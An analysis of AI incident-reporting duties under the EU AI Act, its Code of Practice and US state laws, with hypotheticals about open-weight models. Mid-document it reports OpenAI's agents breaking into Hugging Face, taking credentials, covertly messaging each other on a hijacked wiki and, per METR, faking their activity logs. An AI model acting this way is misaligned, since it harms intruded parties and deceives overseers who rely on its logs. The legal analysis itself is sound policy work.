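The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, which include employment according to National Law Review, now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

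The European Union postponed only the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most duties, including those in Article 26. Article 73 is in another chapter and has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems haven't taken effect, so it doesn't seem to apply to any system yet.

If the logistics company made its discovery today, it would have no duty to report it under these two articles. Discriminating against job applicants by ethnicity is already illegal in the EU, so rejected candidates could still go to court or an equality body, but only if they found out about the discrimination.

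If the company had started using its screening system in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the high-risk rules would apply only once it changed the design significantly. The same goes for new copies of a product that was already on sale before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Replacing one open-weight model with another would probably count as a significant change, though this example isn't in the regulation. Companies with an old system therefore have a reason to leave it unchanged, even if a better model is available.

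### Four ways to fall outside the rules

A small change to the facts can remove the duty to report, even if the harm stays the same.

A parent who runs the same model on a laptop to choose a babysitter is probably using it for a personal, non-professional activity and so isn't a deployer, even if the model rejects applicants with foreign names. This exemption is reasonable, as an authority could hardly inspect family laptops, but it covers a large share of the people who run models at home. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definitions and scope as they stood after the July amendment.

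Next, suppose a landlord with 500 flats uses the model to select tenants, and it rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. The landlord is a deployer because it is a business. But Annex III doesn't list the selection of private tenants, so unless the system also assesses creditworthiness, it probably isn't high-risk, and the landlord doesn't have to report the incident. This is hard to justify, because losing a flat because of one's name is no less serious than losing a warehouse job, and the landlord can see as much in the logs as the logistics company can.

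Suppose the personnel manager deliberately instructed the model to reject people with Moroccan names. The Commission's draft limits reportable harm to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes incidents caused by a user's wrong and unexpected use. The vendor might have nothing to report, even if it heard about the case. The company might still have to report the incident, but a manager who wanted this result won't volunteer it. A colleague might find the instruction, which is stored on the company's server.

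The fraudster with the e-mail about bank details doesn't come under these rules at all, because writing an e-mail isn't a high-risk use.

The EU has gone further against one kind of deliberate misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if a provider didn't intend its system for this, it must take reasonable measures against foreseeable misuse of this kind and respond when it learns that people are getting around those measures. The recitals take into account how a provider released its system, including as open source, so nobody has to recall files already on people's disks. The ban doesn't create a new duty to report incidents.

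Finally, the company may never notice an incident. All the deadlines in Article 73 start when a provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A company that only occasionally checks its system may fail in its duty to monitor it, but it won't miss a reporting deadline for an incident it never notices.

The provider may not notice an incident either. Providers must monitor their systems after selling them, and the Commission has to publish guidance on their monitoring plans by September 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But a system that runs entirely on a customer's server sends the provider no data unless the provider has built in telemetry or the customer agrees to share its logs. Providers would be wise to include telemetry or log sharing in the contract.

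That leaves the candidates to notice a problem. The company must tell them that it uses AI, whereas most victims of a local model never find out that one was used. But each candidate sees only their own rejection. They might discover the pattern if a trade union or journalist sent in pairs of invented CVs, much as AI Forensics did with its invented news stories.

### The separate duty on developers of the largest models

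The Act has other rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

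The July amendment didn't postpone this duty. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An open licence doesn't remove the duty. Article 53(2) excuses providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities, but not if their models pose systemic risk. Article 55 has no exception for open-source models. This makes sense, because publishing a powerful model's weights doesn't make it less capable of causing harm.

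Many models that run on a company's own server are too small for this rule, but the number above the threshold is growing. The experts who led the drafting of a code of practice for the providers of these larger models assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updated it.

Even if the logistics company's model is one of them, its developer might never hear about the rejected candidates. Article 26 requires a deployer to inform the provider of the high-risk system, which is the vendor or the company itself. It does not require the company to inform the developer of the model inside that system.

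### What the Code of Practice expects

The experts' work became the Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Measure 3.5 deals with monitoring a model after release and gives 11 examples of methods, which signatories must take into account but needn't all use. Several don't depend on seeing anyone's prompts:

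| Method | What a developer could learn about downloaded copies |
| --- | --- |
| Searching software repositories | Which published projects and derivatives use the model |
| Examining known malware | The model's name and the prompts, if the attacker left them in the file, as in PromptLock |
| Reading public forums and social media | What users choose to tell each other |
| Offering reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties | What users, testers and victims notice and report |
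| Logging prompts and answers | Nothing, unless whoever runs the copy shares the logs |

The first three methods work best for misuse that people publish or boast about. They wouldn't uncover a discriminatory model in a Dutch personnel department, because nobody there is writing about it online, but a reporting channel could uncover it if the manager knew the channel existed.

Commitment 9 of the Code is meant to make that more likely. Signatories must tell users, companies that build on their models and other third parties where to report incidents. They also have to review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. The model card would be an obvious place for an open-weight developer to put the reporting address, but people who make derivatives would have to copy it onto their own pages, and many don't even copy the use restrictions.

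Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, the limits are similar to those for high-risk systems:

| Type of incident | High-risk system, Article 73 | Model with systemic risk, Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
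| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report should explain the cause and include the prompts and answers that led to the harm. An open-weight developer has to ask whoever ran the model for these, and that person may have deleted the logs or not want to share them. The Code requires information only to the best of the signatory's knowledge and lets signatories record what they don't yet know.

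On 31 July 2026, senior Commission officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). This is good advice for copies that run on a developer's own servers. For copies that run elsewhere, the Code's substitutes for monitoring are about as much as anyone could reasonably demand, but they will still miss most incidents that nobody reports.

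### What OpenAI had to report

The officials were reacting partly to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents earlier that month. OpenAI also disclosed the intrusion to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis for Lawfare, that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

A duty to report is easiest to argue for under the Code, which OpenAI has signed. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems and takes credentials has very likely caused a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its models were involved, so its first report was due by 25 July.

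The Act itself is less clear, because its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. Without the Code, someone would have to show that the intrusion had, for example, seriously harmed property or infringed rules that protect fundamental rights, such as those on personal data.

Whether the model has been released could also matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market, and that OpenAI mainly blamed an internal research model it had never released. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If OpenAI had been testing only the unreleased model, it could have argued that it had no duty to report the incident. Signatories of the Code promise to track and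 report incidents along a model's "entire lifecycle", which includes development before release, but it is doubtful whether this covers a model that never reaches the market.

A second case may not meet the requirement of harm. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to each other. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable damage, so it's unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any. OpenAI sent the Commission a report, but a spokesperson wouldn't say when. Under the OECD's definitions, the takeover might be only a hazard, and the Act doesn't require reports of hazards. For the largest models, leaving hazards out seems like a mistake, since agents that ignore their limits without doing damage are a warning that other agents might do damage.

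The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. The Commission can ask these questions of companies that run their own models and can search their own records.

Article 55 clearly applies to an open-weight developer if its model poses a systemic risk, because the model is on the market. But if a stranger had used that model to break into Hugging Face from a private server, the developer's five days to report the incident would have started only when it learned that its model was involved. Hugging Face couldn't have told the developer, because Hugging Face's staff hadn't been able to identify the model.

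## US state laws that put the duty to report on developers

California, New York and Illinois also require the developers of the largest models to report incidents, but their laws cover far fewer kinds of incident than the EU's. None of the three laws requires the people who run a model to report. If a hospital's local model contributes to a patient's death, the hospital doesn't have to report it under these laws, and the developer will rarely know about it.

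### What California counts as a critical safety incident

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A "frontier developer" must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models, which means one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
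- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

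SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. So the law will almost never cover the models that people run on laptops. It encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

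All frontier developers must report, but under the law only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

### Who gets the report

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

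Members of the public can use the same confidential website, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But a victim's family would have trouble explaining why an event qualifies if they don't know which model was involved. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law has no provision for passing them to the model's developer, who might be able to warn other users.

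The public can't request individual reports. The office will instead publish anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident but have shorter deadlines. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

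| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
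| First public summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

### Deaths caused with a derivative

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer publishes the weights of a model above the threshold. A stranger removes its safeguards and republishes it. Criminals run the modified model on their own servers to break into a hospital group's network and demand a ransom. The hospitals' systems fail, and three patients die.

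The developer probably wouldn't have to report these deaths. It had published the weights, so nobody needed special permission to download them. If its licence prohibited removing the safeguards, someone could argue that the stranger's modification was unauthorised and led to the deaths, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether breaking a licence is enough to make a modification unauthorised. That argument wouldn't work if the licence allowed any modification.

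Three deaths are also far too few for a catastrophic risk. If 60 patients had died, the attack would be reportable if the criminals' agents had acted on their own, but not if a person had directed every step, because it would then have had human oversight.

The law does not define "loss of control." The criminals kept control of the model, which did what they wanted. A court would probably reject the argument that the developer lost control when it published the weights, because the legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as separate dangers. The argument is also broad, since almost any death involving a published frontier model might then count.

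The deception category doesn't fit either, because the developer has no controls or monitoring on the criminals' servers for a model to get around.

It is also unclear whether a derivative still counts as the developer's model. SB 53 covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" and doesn't mention derivatives. One argument for counting the derivative is that it consists largely of weights that took more than 10^26 operations to train. SB 1047, a broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, at one stage covered derivatives "controlled by the developer", according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The criminals' copy would hardly have met that description. Lawyers could use the lack of similar wording in SB 53 to argue either side.

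A third party who removes a model's safeguards has no duty to report under these laws. The duty falls on frontier developers, who must have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power themselves. Removing safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that amount.

### When the developer can be said to know

Take the version with 60 deaths and autonomous agents, and assume that the derivative counts.

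| Date in 2027 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | The attack takes place |
| 10 March | The police announce that the attackers used AI agents |
| 20 March | A security company sends the developer prompts from a seized server and the hash of the model file |
| 2 April | The developer confirms that the file is a derivative of its model |

The announcement on 10 March wouldn't start the reporting period, since the agents could have used any developer's model. California's deadline depends on what "discovering" means, which SB 53 doesn't define. The report is due by 4 April if the developer discovered the incident on 20 March, or by 17 April if it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the match.

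Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The security company's evidence would probably be enough, so the report would be due on 23 March. New York uses the same test but adds an alternative starting point, "a determination" that an incident has occurred. The law doesn't specify which date applies if the two differ, but the earlier one makes more sense because a developer could otherwise postpone its report by leaving its investigation unfinished.

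California would do well to adopt the Illinois wording.

### Does the developer have to look?

None of the three laws explicitly requires a developer to search for misuse of downloaded copies. The closest requirement is that large developers publish a safety framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined.

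However, the developer decides what to promise. If it promises to search public derivatives and hacking forums every week, it risks a fine whenever it misses a week, a risk it can avoid by promising only to review reports it receives. The EU's Code of Practice at least gives its signatories a list of monitoring methods to consider. From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to check each year whether large developers follow their frameworks, but an auditor can't penalise a developer for promising too little.

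Two other provisions may help information reach the developer or the state. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a way to contact it, so the security company would have somewhere to send its evidence. SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. Such an employee who saw the evidence on 20 March could report a company that ignored it.

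### The Hugging Face intrusion under these laws

Arnold and Llerena applied the shared definition to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so it could qualify only under the deception category. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that OpenAI had arguably not designed its test to provoke this. They found it hardest to show that the intrusion demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

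As of July 2026, public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has since found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That finding makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

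State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the intrusion. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 as well, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without a report under SB 53. He opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the intrusion (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The case may end without a ruling on whether OpenAI had to report anything.

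### Should the duty be wider?

Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require a developer to report only once it is established that a model's behaviour was deceptive or showed a greater risk. They argue that an authority needs the report to find this out. They would also require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety measures, even if nobody was harmed. Because the required report is so short, they want authorities to have the power to demand details.

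These proposals would work best for models that companies run themselves, because the developer of a downloaded model has no logs or internal alerts that an authority could demand.

There are also reasons to keep the duty narrow. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature says the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though it accepts that these companies' models may need legislation later. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" to the most powerful and expensive models.

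A much broader duty, such as one to report every harm that anyone attributes to a developer's model, could also overwhelm the authorities with minor reports. gpt-oss-120b had 3 million downloads a month, so one complaint for every 10,000 downloads would mean 300 complaints a month. A company that hosts its model could check many of these against its logs. An open-weight developer would have to investigate each one without such logs or forward them all unchecked, and a small developer might stop publishing weights as a result.

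Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden of reporting, such as a brief initial notice with details later, and periodic reports for less urgent events. For open-weight models, a modest extension would require developers to pass on credible evidence that their model, or a derivative of it, contributed to a death. This would cover the three hospital patients without requiring the developer to search for cases, and it would probably produce few reports.

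New York could move in this direction fairly quickly, because its new office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider the views of the open-source community. But the review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

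The three states can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state rules if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws with a weaker rule, developers would have to report even less.

### Colorado's duties on deployers

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required both developers of high-risk AI systems and organisations that use them, including those that run them locally, to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. The state postponed the Act from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and then replaced it on 14 May, before it took effect.

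The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). It drops the duty to notify the attorney general of discrimination and instead requires deployers to inform the people affected (Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*).

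If the logistics company with the discriminatory model were in Denver, it would have to tell applicants that it uses automated decision-making. It would have to explain the system's role to rejected applicants within 30 days of the rejection, and tell them how to request the system's name, version and developer. They could also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, where commercially reasonable. It is less clear whether the company would have to name the open-weight model inside a system it had built itself.

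The company would also have to keep records for three years, compared with six months for logs under the EU's rules. But the three-year records need only show that the company complied with the law, and might include the system's version but none of the CVs or the model's answers.

The law covers businesses that use such systems for important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and several other services. It would cover the landlord with 500 flats, whom the EU's rules probably don't cover. It would not cover a parent choosing a babysitter, because the parent isn't doing business. Hospitals are largely exempt when they treat patients, but not when they hire staff. The developer of a general-purpose open-weight model normally has no duties under the law, particularly if it doesn't know that somebody has built its model into a hiring system.

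If the Denver company discovered the discrimination itself, it could correct the model without telling any authority. The attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix a violation, but would first have to learn of the violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position.
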